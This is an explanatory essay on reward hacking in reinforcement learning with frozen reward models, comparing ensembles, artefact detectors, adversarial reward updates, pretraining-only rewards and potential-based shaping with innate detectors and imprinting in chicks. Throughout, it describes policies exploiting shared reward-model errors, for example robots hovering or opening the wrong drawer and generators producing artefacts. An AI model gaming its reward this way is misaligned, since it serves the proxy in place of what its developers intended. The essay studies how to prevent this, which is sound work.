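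All these rules except the thresholds also need the scores to be on comparable scales. Consider four pictures that get 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 from a preference model and 0.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0 from an object detector. The minimum is always the preference score, so the object detector has no effect. In the mean, the object detector dominates, because its scores are about 27 times as spread out. Liu, He and Li (2026), in the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe a method called Multi-GRPO that avoids this. It computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then takes a weighted sum:

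A = Σ wₖ Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the advantage under reward k and wₖ is that reward's weight. Each reward's influence then depends on its weight, not its units. But dividing by a very small spread can turn trivial differences into large advantages, as in the earlier example of a classifier slightly biased against a dialect.

### Why shared errors set the limit

Suppose each of two detectors wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad outputs, and a reward requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, the pair accepts

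0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 percent of bad outputs, a hundred times fewer than either detector alone. But if 0.5 percent of bad outputs fool both detectors, the joint rate can't be lower than 0.5 percent. The second detector has then only halved the errors.

More detectors with the same weakness don't help. Let s be the share of bad outputs that fool every detector, and let each detector independently accept a share q of the rest. Then k detectors together accept

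s + (1 − s) · qᵏ

If every detector accepts the same 0.5 percent of bad outputs (s = 0.005), and each independently accepts 0.5 percent of the rest (q = 0.005), then one detector accepts about 1 percent of bad outputs. Two detectors both accept 0.5025 percent, and ten all accept 0.5 percent. If the ten detectors' errors were fully independent, the chance that all ten would accept a bad output would be negligible.

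Training makes shared errors more important than they appear from these rates. An output that only one detector wrongly accepts no longer earns a reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Shared errors still earn a reward, and training can make them more common until they dominate, as it can with the rare false positives of a single model. The policy also has to move only slightly further to exploit two detectors than one. If nearly all of the starting model's outputs are bad, producing only errors that both detectors accept requires a KL divergence of about 5.3 nats when the joint error rate is 0.5 percent, compared with 4.6 nats for a single detector with a 1 percent error rate.

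Two detectors can have nearly independent errors on ordinary outputs and still fail together on the unusual outputs that training leads to, so testing them on ordinary outputs may not reveal this.

### Early experiments with ensembles

In 2023, two groups tested whether ensembles of reward models, meaning several models trained for the same task, could prevent over-optimisation in language models.

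Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed Gao and colleagues in using a large "gold" model as the true reward. They trained several proxies from different random starting points and combined them in cautious ways. One method took the lowest score. Another took the mean and subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

R = mean(r₁, …, rₖ) − λ · variance(r₁, …, rₖ)

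where λ sets the size of the penalty. With best-of-n sampling, these methods almost eliminated over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The benefits remained when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data could give very different scores to a trained policy's outputs. Combining their scores in an ensemble worked better than using a single model. The gain was larger when the members had been pretrained from different random seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

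A penalty on variance between reward models lowers the reward for an output that only one model in five scores too high. If all five give it the same inflated score, the variance is zero and the policy gets the full reward. Models trained on the same comparisons will probably learn the same misleading patterns from them, such as a link between length and quality.

### Image rewards that overlook the same faults

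Separately trained image models differ much more than two copies of one reward model, so they might be expected to share fewer errors. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

- HPS, the CLIP-based preference model that Clark and colleagues also used.
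- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each single reward mostly improved the qualities it measured and harmed others. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less accurately. Its run was also the least stable, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple, less attractive scenes with the required objects in the middle.

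Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier and more balanced improvements, but the colours were still too strong. All four versions also produced pictures with structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Both HPS and Grounding DINO penalised these artefacts only weakly, if at all.

To check this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but people had labelled one as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. A reward model got one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

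| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

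The accuracy figures combine tied scores with wrong rankings. Grounding DINO usually gave both pictures the same score, which would not train a generator to add or remove an artefact. When its scores differed, it was right in 46 of 59 cases. MANIQA and the aesthetic score rated the flawed picture higher more often than chance would explain, so training on either could encourage artefacts.

Changing the combination rule wouldn't solve this. In one example pair, the clean picture scored 0.329 on HPS and the flawed one scored 0.336, while both scored 0.4 on Grounding DINO and 1.0 on ORM. The flawed picture therefore ranks higher whether the three scores are combined by mean, minimum or product.

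### Adding a detector for the missing fault

Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward model specifically for artefacts. ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a frozen vision-language model, and asks it whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is

R = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

where p(yes) and p(no) are the model's probabilities for the two answers. A search over instructions, similar to the one that Gumbsch and colleagues used for robots, improved the wording of the question with about 200 labelled pictures. The resulting prompt mentions faults such as blending errors and badly placed objects, and tells the model to ignore deliberately surreal styles.

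The 80 percent accuracy may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test pictures. The trained generators are better evidence. The next table shows overall scores, multiplied by 100, for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades pictures.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
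|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | – | 46.9 | – |
| HPS | 35.9 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 32.9 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| ORM | 37.0 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 37.9 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 52.3 |

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave a higher score than either alone, even without ArtifactReward. On the larger generator, HPS alone lowered the score from its value before training, Grounding DINO alone hardly changed it, and the two together raised it by almost five points. Combining rewards therefore seems to help even when they share some of their errors.

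ArtifactReward raised the overall score in every row, and it raised realism, which makes up a fifth of that score, much more. For the 7B generator trained on HPS, realism rose from 47.5 to 66.1. The aesthetic grade fell from 65.3 to 58.2, probably because the colours became less intense.

The benefit was smaller when the original rewards already complemented each other. On a second benchmark, the 7B generator trained with HPS and Grounding DINO got almost the same total with ArtifactReward (1.0152) as without it (1.0156). All the benchmark grades also come from models, which may miss some of the same faults as the rewards. Human comparisons of the trained generators' pictures would be more convincing.

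### Updating the reward model instead

Adding a detector works only for faults that someone has already noticed. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the reward model change as the generator finds errors in it. Its method, Adv-GRPO, uses eight good reference pictures for each prompt, made with another image generator, Qwen-Image.

When the reward is the preference model PickScore, training proceeds as follows:

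1. The generator, Stable Diffusion 3, makes a group of 16 pictures for a prompt, and PickScore rates them.
2. GRPO makes the higher-scoring pictures more probable.
3. The program compares the average score of the generated pictures with that of the reference pictures.
4. If the generated pictures score higher, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking. It then trains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher and the generated pictures lower.

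The loss for the reward model is

loss = −E[log R(x_ref)] − E[log(1 − R(x_gen))]

where R is treated as the probability that a picture is a reference, x_ref is a reference picture and x_gen a generated one. A feature that earned a high score only because of an error in PickScore should lose its value, provided the reference pictures don't share it.

Mao and colleagues compared this with Flow-GRPO, which trained the same generator against a frozen PickScore. The generator's PickScore rating rose from 21.70 before training to 22.78 with updates and 22.82 without. In pairwise comparisons on 100 prompts, human evaluators preferred the image quality of the version trained with updates 70 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the updated version had less reward hacking, because people made the judgements and the two versions had nearly the same proxy reward.

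Updating did not remove all of PickScore's bias. People preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's for their aesthetics, but image quality still declined.

A second version uses DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions or preference labels. DINOv2's weights stay frozen, but a small classifier takes its features of the whole picture and of randomly chosen patches, and learns to tell reference pictures from generated ones. The classifier's output is the reward. People preferred this version's aesthetics to the original generator's in 72.4 percent of comparisons. Another generator was trained on a frozen reward, the similarity between DINOv2's features for the generated and reference pictures. People preferred the classifier version's aesthetics to that generator's in 75.2 percent of comparisons. So it may be enough to update a small part of the reward and keep the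 large pretrained network fixed.

The paper also includes a test of combined cues. One reward used optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in a picture, to check whether the generator had written the requested words. Mao and colleagues couldn't train this reward as they had trained PickScore, so they combined it with a CLIP comparison to a reference picture:

R = λ · R_OCR + (1 − λ) · similarity

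With this reward, 91 percent of the text was accurate, the same as with OCR alone, and people preferred the aesthetics in 85.3 percent of comparisons. The second cue rewarded the generator for keeping the rest of the picture attractive while it learned to render text. Combining OCR with PickScore was less successful. Text accuracy was again 91 percent, but the PickScore rating ended at 21.60, slightly below its starting value. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing rewards that respond differently to training.

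Adversarial updating also has drawbacks. The reference pictures define what counts as good, so the generator may learn Qwen-Image's quirks as well as its strengths. A classifier can also rely on any difference between the reference and generated pictures, including one that doesn't matter to people. For PickScore, the update depends on average scores. If a generator exploits an error on only a few prompts, its average may never rise above that of the references, and the error will remain. Finally, the meaning of a given score changes during training, which makes progress harder to follow.

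### Which differences between cues matter

Combining two detectors is most useful when they fail for different reasons. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using different random seeds makes failures differ only a little, while separate pretraining makes them differ more. Different training data can help further, but only if the data train one detector to detect what the other misses. HPS was trained on people's preferences and Grounding DINO on labelled objects, yet neither reliably penalised an extra limb. ArtifactReward also judges still pictures and is built on a general-purpose model, but it did better because a small set of labelled examples had trained it to detect the fault that the others missed.

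Adding sound or touch to video should remove errors that come from the picture itself. An object hidden from the camera is hidden from every model that uses only that camera's images. But two models that use different inputs can still make the same mistake about the task, for example if both respond to any drawer opening, regardless of which drawer the instruction named.

For robots, a physical measurement could be more useful than another learned reward model. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, training with either of two frozen video models, Robometer or RoboReward 8B, made the arm open the wrong drawer more often. Requiring high scores from both models might therefore have helped little. A position sensor on the middle drawer would have read zero whenever the arm moved only the upper one, however convincing the video looked. Signals from an animal's body, such as a full stomach, may provide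 a similar check. A sensor can fail, and it can't detect whether the robot knocked over a lamp on the way to the drawer, so the video model would still be needed. None of these experiments compared a second learned reward model with a physical sensor, but the drawer example is a reason to try the sensor first when a task has something simple to measure.

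## Does it help to use the detector's reward only for a limited period?

As long as a policy trains on scores from several detectors, it can keep searching for errors they share, no matter how an engineer combines the detectors. Another possible defence is to use the scores only for a limited time. In the first few days after hatching, for example, young birds learn which object to follow, with help from a crude innate preference.

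### How a chick learns whom to follow

In imprinting, a newly hatched chick approaches a conspicuous moving object, learns what it looks like, and then stays close to it. The object is normally the chick's mother. In laboratories, chicks also imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays, and 15 minutes of exposure can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*.

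The innate preference and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). This eliminated learned preferences for artificial objects such as a coloured box, but only weakened the preference for a stuffed jungle fowl. By taking the fowl apart and rearranging the pieces, researchers traced the remaining attraction to the head and neck. Later experiments narrowed it down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Chicks also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator, so the detector is not very selective.

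McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that a toxin that impairs imprinting leaves the innate attraction to the fowl intact, which is further evidence that the two processes are separate. He supports a two-process theory, in which the innate attraction brings the chick close to an animal and the chick then learns that animal's features through imprinting. Morton and Johnson's account of how babies learn about faces grew out of this work on chicks.

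The innate attraction can still pull a chick towards a hen after the chick has begun to learn about something else. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, gave chicks a choice between a rotating stuffed fowl and a rotating red box. The preference for the fowl grew over time, even in chicks that had been trained on the box.

### What opens and closes the sensitive period

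Chicks usually imprint within 24 to 48 hours of hatching, but *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* notes that the sensitive period can last a few days longer if no suitable object appears. T3 helps to open this period. Its level in the brain peaks around hatching, and imprinting raises it further. Drugs that stop the body from making T3 block imprinting.

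Chicks kept in the dark normally can't imprint by the fourth day after hatching. An injection of T3 half an hour before training lets them imprint on the fourth or sixth day, but not on the eighth. Chicks that received T3 on the first day could still imprint on the eighth. Even so, McCabe's newer review puts the limit at about ten days, so something besides T3 must also help close the period.

The sensitive period for imprinting ends partly because of imprinting itself. Once a chick knows one object well, it avoids strange ones and so gets little chance to become attached to them. *Imprinting and Attachment* argues that the period ends when the bird can tell familiar objects from new ones, and that learning may not be complete by then. This fits evidence in McCabe's earlier review that a chick that avoids a second object can still imprint on it after enough exposure.

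If training ends when the policy has learned enough, an engineer doesn't have to guess the right number of updates, but the policy may have learned the wrong thing. A chick's sensitive period, for example, can end after the chick has learned to follow a box. A rule that ended training once the proxy reward was high enough would have the same fault, since false positives can also produce a high proxy reward.

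### Byrnes's sketch of a temporary teacher

Byrnes has suggested how a crude detector could train a better one and then stop. His example is a gosling, and the account is speculative:

1. During a few hours after hatching, a simple visual circuit in the brainstem responds to anything roughly like a mother.
2. Each response sends a training signal to a Thought Assessor, which learns to recognise the pattern of activity in the Learning Subsystem at that moment.
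3. When the period ends, the training signal stops permanently and the assessor no longer changes.
4. The assessor's output now helps determine the reward for seeing the mother and staying near her.

If this is right, a boot that could have triggered the original circuit might not trigger the learned assessor, because the assessor has learned what one particular goose looks like. But if the gosling saw only the boot during the sensitive period, the assessor would have learned to recognise the boot.

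Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply and offers the sketch mainly as an exercise. The third step fits poorly with evidence that chicks can imprint on a second object. A fixed assessor could also become less accurate as the Learning Subsystem changes how it represents the mother. Byrnes considers letting the assessor train itself whenever it is very confident, but he isn't sure whether this would keep it accurate or lead it to respond to noise.

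### Four ways to limit a reward model's influence

Engineers have at least four options, which differ in what guides the policy afterwards.

| Option | What guides the policy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stop training early | Nothing; the policy stops changing |
| Fade the reward out | Any other reward that remains |
| Use the reward only in pretraining | A reward for the task itself |
| Have the reward model label examples for a successor | A second reward model trained on those labels |

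A simple model of training helps to compare them. Suppose an output's probability p grows at a rate that depends on how far its reward r is above the policy's average reward r̄:

dp/dt = p · (r − r̄)

After training for a time t, the probabilities are proportional to

p(0) · exp(r · t)

This is the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with t in place of 1/β, so the earlier example of a rare false positive can also describe a training run. At t = 5, 97 percent of the outputs are good, but by t = 20 this falls to 8 percent and nearly all the rest are false positives.

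### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest option and needs no second reward during training. It works best when the true reward rises before it falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It can't help if the reward model rewards the wrong behaviour more from the beginning. For example, when a robot had to put a nut on a peg, the unmodified model accepted unfinished attempts more often than finished ones, so there may have been no good time to stop.

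Choosing when to stop requires some measure of the true reward. Suppose a policy's true success rate falls from 80 to 75 percent between two checkpoints. For this difference to be twice its standard error, people would have to label about 560 outputs from each checkpoint. Ten checkpoints would need 5,600 labels, which may be practical for pictures but is a lot for attempts by a real robot. An engineer with that many labels could also use them to correct the reward model.

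Signals that are easier to compute can help decide when to stop, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' measure of how well a policy has learned its rubric. But early stopping isn't always the best restraint, and Clark and colleagues had more success shrinking the added weights.

### Fading the reward out

An engineer can instead multiply the reward by a weight w that falls gradually from 1 to 0. In the simple model, the training time t is then replaced by

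W = ∫ w(t) dt

which is the area under the graph of the weight. A steady fade over 40 units of time gives W = 20, the same as using the full reward for 20 units and then stopping. The policy ends up with exactly as many false positives either way. In practice, a gradual fade could still help because the policy's critic, which predicts future reward, would have more time to adjust.

Fading has two less obvious problems when the detector supplies the only reward. With a fixed KL penalty, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward. The best policy then moves back towards the starting model, and continued training undoes what the policy has learned, good and bad. With GRPO, the fade may have no effect at all, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards:

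(w · r − w · mean) / (w · standard deviation) = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

If the detector provides the only reward, gradually lowering its weight has no effect until the weight reaches exactly zero, because the weight cancels when GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A gradual fade therefore needs another reward to take over. If the engineer adds the two rewards before GRPO divides by the spread, lowering the detector's weight reduces its influence relative to the other reward. Applying the weights to separately computed advantages, as Multi-GRPO does, makes the fade easier to control.

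### Using image rewards only in pretraining

Language Reward Modulated Pretraining (LAMP) is a tested version of the third option. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of three vision-language models along expert attempts at robot tasks. The scores were noisy and didn't rise smoothly as the robot made progress. The researchers concluded that such scores were too unreliable to teach a finished skill but might still encourage a robot to practise useful movements.

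The reward comes from R3M, a frozen model trained on first-person videos of people with written descriptions. R3M compares the current image with the first image of the episode and scores how well an instruction explains the change. Pretraining takes place in a simulator and repeats these steps:

1. The program places random household objects in front of a robot arm. It usually covers the table and walls with textures from real videos.
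2. It chooses an instruction, such as picking up one of the objects, from a varied set written with ChatGPT.
3. The policy receives the instruction and controls the arm for an episode.
4. R3M scores every image, and the program adds a bonus for novelty.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the stored episodes.

The pretraining reward is

r = 0.9 · novelty + 0.1 · R3M score

The novelty bonus comes from an earlier method, Plan2Explore. It trains several networks to predict what will happen next and gives a larger bonus where their predictions differ more, which sends the arm into unfamiliar situations. The R3M score is meant to steer this exploration towards objects and actions that people would find meaningful.

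Chicks also show a temporary interest in novelty while they imprint. In an experiment described in McCabe's earlier review, chicks could press a pedal to see either a familiar colour or a new one. After 15 minutes of exposure to the familiar colour, they pressed to see the new one, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. McCabe suggests that this interest helps a chick learn what its mother looks like from different angles.

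After pretraining, Adeniji and colleagues stopped using the R3M score and gave the policy a single instruction for each new task. A hand-written program with access to the objects' true positions now supplied the reward. The tasks came from RLBench, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and included picking up a cup, pushing a button, taking the lid off a saucepan and putting a phone on its base.

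LAMP consistently learned better than a policy with no pretraining, and did as well as or better than one pretrained only on Plan2Explore's novelty bonus. The paper presents these results as learning curves averaged over three runs, without a table of success rates, so the gains are hard to put into a single number. The 100,000 steps of pretraining also added 20 to 24 hours of training time.

Further tests gave mixed results on how much the R3M score contributes. Pretraining on the score alone worked about as well as pretraining on novelty alone, and combining the two worked best. On the cup task, Adeniji and colleagues replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. The snippets worked about as well as sensible instructions without the novelty bonus, but much worse with it. The meaning of the instructions therefore seems to matter mainly when it directs the search for novelty, though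 this evidence comes from one task.

Training on many instructions might also make the reward harder to exploit. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that a policy trained this way is less likely to specialise in R3M's errors on one instruction. That is plausible for errors specific to one wording, but an error shared across instructions would be rewarded repeatedly.

LAMP shows that a noisy detector can be useful early in training, but the experiment didn't test for reward hacking. It didn't include a policy that kept receiving the R3M score during the final tasks, or measure how often policies exploited that score. It also relied on a good reward for each final task, so an engineer without one can't copy the method directly.

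### Training a successor

The fourth option doesn't need a hand-written task reward. The frozen model labels examples, a second model learns from the labels, and the second model then supplies the reward. The preference model in *Constitutional AI* was a second model of this kind. Byrnes's sketch has the same structure, with the brainstem circuit as the first model and the Thought Assessor as the second.

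The successor can improve on its teacher if the training examples contain better cues than the one the teacher uses. A successor to the three-blob detector, trained on pictures of real faces, might learn to use skin and noses as cues and so reject three blobs on a blank board. But this isn't guaranteed, because the easiest way to reproduce the teacher's judgements could be to detect three blobs.

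An engineer should also collect the labels before the policy has trained much against the detector. In the example of the rare false positive, the starting model produces 2,000 good outputs for every false positive, so more than 99.9 percent of the outputs that the detector rates highly are good. At t = 20, only about 8 percent are. However, a successor trained on early labels may be less accurate on the trained policy's outputs, which look different from the starting model's.

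Retiring the detector also doesn't end the optimisation, because the policy then trains against the successor. If the successor is frozen, optimisation can keep searching for its errors until training ends. Fresh human labels could correct the successor during training, but labels from the detector would correct only the errors that the detector doesn't share.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

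If a true reward is available, there is another way to use a detector without letting it decide the final behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a certain kind of bonus, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the policy moves from s to s′, the bonus is

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

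where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which each later reward counts for less.

The proof that this is safe is short. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)

Every term cancels except the first and last potentials, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state's potential is set to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's total from that state.

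The theorem also has a converse. If a bonus depends on the states and action but does not have this form, there is some environment and true reward for which every policy that is best with the bonus is suboptimal without it.

A raw similarity score doesn't have the required form. Let c(s′) be the similarity of the new image to the goal. The theorem would require some potential Φ with

c(s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

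for every pair of states. The left side doesn't depend on the old state s, so Φ has to be the same in every state. But then c has to be the same in every state too, and a constant score contains no information about the task.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for closing a window, which ends the episode, and also earns the raw similarity between its camera image and the goal at every step. The similarity is 0.25 whenever the arm is near the window, including at the start. With γ = 0.99, hovering there forever earns 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 points. Closing the window after 50 steps earns about 10.5 points, 9.9 from similarity and 0.6 from the task, so the best policy never closes the window.

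Using the similarity as a potential reverses this. Hovering now earns 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025 per step, or −0.25 in total, while closing the window earns 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Fu and colleagues' robot arm hovered near a window without touching the handle. This kind of bonus would at least have removed the long-term advantage of hovering.

R3M's score doesn't meet the condition either, because it compares each image with the first one rather than the previous one. This mattered less in LAMP, which no longer included the score in the reward for the final tasks.

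If a system's only reward is the bonus from a frozen model, every policy earns the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus can't teach the task. When there is also a true reward, the bonus preserves the best policy, but a bad potential can still slow learning or lead the learner to settle on a worse policy before it finds the best one.

In one simple setting, potential-based shaping is almost a mathematical version of a sensitive period. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for algorithms that store a value for each action in a table, adding the shaping bonus has the same effect as changing the table's initial values. The detector's advice then affects where learning begins, and experience with the true reward can gradually correct it.

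### Early mistakes and lost lessons

A limited period caps how much a policy trains against the detector, but some mistakes may outlast the period, as early attachments can in chicks. In experiments described in McCabe's earlier review, chicks imprinted on a green or a blue ball, then spent a long time with a ball of the other colour, and their preference reversed. When another team isolated chicks for three days after the second exposure, the original preference returned. A later experiment confirmed that the first attachment tends to come back, whichever object the chick saw first.

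In the simple model of training, a policy could become stuck if it trains on the detector's reward for too long. After training on the detector for W = 20, the policy produces about 11 false positives for every good output. If the true reward then gives 1 to good outputs and 0 to everything else, training for another 5 units reduces this ratio to about 0.07, so the policy recovers quickly. After W = 40, it produces about 243,000 false positives for every good output. With 256 outputs per update, it would produce a good one only about once in 950 updates, so there would almost never be a success for the true reward to reinforce.

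Early training may also have lasting effects inside the networks. Zhang and colleagues tried to undo these effects by periodically resetting part of the critic. Without such a reset, some of the detector's influence might remain after its reward is replaced.

The opposite risk is that later training erases the useful lessons. McCabe's newer review describes an experiment in which chicks trained for 15 minutes had preferences as strong the next day as chicks trained for an hour, if they saw nothing new in between. Exposure to a new object weakened these preferences, but less so after longer training. An engineer may face a similar trade-off, because a short period with the detector leaves less time for reward hacking but may also make what the policy learns easier to erase.

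It is also unclear whether the detector should ever be switched off completely. In Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn's experiment, the innate preference for a fowl continued to grow in chicks trained on a red box. This could help a chick correct an early mistake. A frozen reward model could likewise help correct a flawed successor, as long as the two make different errors.

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether using a frozen model's reward for only a limited period protects against reward hacking. A good test would train several policies on the same frozen reward model for different lengths of time, then give them all the same second reward. It would also need one policy that received the second reward from the start and one that kept the frozen model's reward throughout. Without the policy trained only on the second reward, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came entirely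 from that reward being better.

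## Where does the comparison with innate detectors break down?

Using several cues and relying on a detector only for a limited period are ideas from animal learning. They may not carry over to machines, because innate detectors and frozen reward models differ in origin, in what they measure and in how strongly a learner optimizes against them. They also make mistakes for different reasons. An innate detector responds to something as simple as three dark blobs, perhaps because genes have no way to refer to a richer concept, whereas an engineer can specify one for a reward model by typing "a humanoid robot kneeling".

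### Why genes may be unable to point to a concept

Alex Turner described the problem in July 2022. Suppose an engineer wants an AI system to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training where that concept will form or how the network will encode it. So nobody can write a program in advance that reads off the system's estimate of how many trees there are.

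Turner argued that the same problem applies to genes. If the cortex starts out with random connections, the concept of death forms in a different place and a different code in each person's brain. No gene could then build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, so no gene could directly make people afraid of it. He applied the argument to thoughts about one's family, being cheated and seeking power. Genes can still build circuits that respond to the senses, because nerve fibres from the eye arrive at predictable places.

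Turner objects to the idea that these concepts might form in predictable places, at least relative to one another, because people blind from birth develop a very different layout of the cortex. A circuit tied to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. Yet blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, as Byrnes writes in a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

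The small number of genes also supports Turner's view, though less strongly. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of Turner's wider theory of values, compares roughly 25,000 genes with 100 trillion synapses. Genes clearly can't specify every connection, but they might still specify a few important ones.

### Ways around the obstacle

Critics suggested several ways genes could locate a learned concept without specifying in advance where it would be in the brain. For example, the genome could encode a few rough pictures of trees, and once the brain had developed, some process could find the neuron that responded most strongly to them. The pictures could be far cruder than the concept itself, because they would only have to distinguish it from the other concepts the brain had already formed.

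This is easier to imagine for trees than for death, which has no typical appearance. The same critic suggested that genes could specify death by its relations to other experiences, since it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to act. A defender of Turner's view replied that children often have to learn from adults that death isn't a long sleep, and that people could dislike death simply because it would prevent everything else they want. Turner accepted that such schemes were possible in principle but thought they were unlikely to have evolved.

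Another suggestion was that an innate circuit could become linked to the right concept by firing at the same time as it during some early period, as in Byrnes's gosling example. Turner agreed that this could work for the concept of a mother, whom a chick can see, but he couldn't think of a simple sensory cue that would reliably indicate being cheated.

In August 2022, Turner estimated a 3 percent chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events of this kind. In October 2024 he raised his estimate to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a training method he had helped develop. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) showed that an engineer can decide before training where in a network a concept will form.

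Researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model with 20 layers, each of which adds to a shared list of numbers. Whenever the model had to predict the word "California", they blocked the learning signal to all but one of those numbers in 13 of the layers. They otherwise trained the model normally. Afterwards, that number was most closely associated with "California", followed by words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had received no special treatment. Raising the number made the model write about California.

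A brain could conceivably do something similar. While a face detector fires, a signal from the brainstem could confine learning to one region of the cortex, and concepts related to people would then form there. Turner says it's unclear whether genes do this. The program also had the advantage of recognising the word "California" exactly, while genes would still need a cue for when to send the signal.

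### Identifying letters without labels

In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) tested whether relations between concepts are enough to identify them. Their learner saw a long sequence of unlabeled images of handwritten letters that spelled out text from Wikipedia. The researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way so that the learner couldn't use any built-in knowledge of shapes.

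Its only innate knowledge was a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, "h" follows "t" about 14 percent of the time. Training used the table as follows:

1. A small network, the encoder, looks at two consecutive images and gives each a probability of being each of the 26 letters.
2. The table turns the probabilities for the first image into a prediction for the second.
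3. Training adjusts the encoder so that this prediction agrees with its own reading of the second image.

If eᵢⱼ is the encoder's probability that the second image of pair i is letter j, and dᵢⱼ is the table's prediction, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ · eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ) ]

where i and k run over the N pairs. The division prevents an easy way of cheating. An encoder that gave the same answer for every image would always agree with itself, but its probabilities would cancel out and leave a loss of log N, no better than guessing. An encoder that reads every letter correctly does better by the average of

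log [ P(second letter | first letter) / P(second letter) ]

For "t" followed by "h", this is log(0.14 / 0.037), or about 1.3. The encoder can therefore lower its loss only by finding the regularities shown in the table.

Single-letter frequencies are not enough to identify each letter correctly. In the Wikipedia text, "h" and "l" are almost equally common, so an encoder that swapped them would match those frequencies about as well. The swap would show up in the frequencies of letter pairs, because "tl" would be far too common.

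Pickett and colleagues then tested whether the encoder could detect a trigger word, "fnord", in new images. Half of the test strings were "fnord" and half were other five-letter strings. In a harder version, a category of photographs stood for each letter, such as apples for "a" and beds for "f". The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | "Fnord", handwriting | Single letters, handwriting | "Fnord", photographs | Single letters, photographs |
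|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 99.9 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 23–24 |
| Single-letter frequencies (two versions) | 64–69 | 4–5 | 47–56 | 4–5 |
| Same encoder, trained with labels | – | 82.3 | – | 33.4 |
| Guessing | 50 | 3.8 | 50 | 3.8 |

On handwriting, the table of letter pairs worked almost as well as labels. The method also detected 2,000 other trigger strings, some of which never occurred in the training text, with an average accuracy of 99.1 percent. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can link innate knowledge to concepts whose location and appearance nobody knew in advance.

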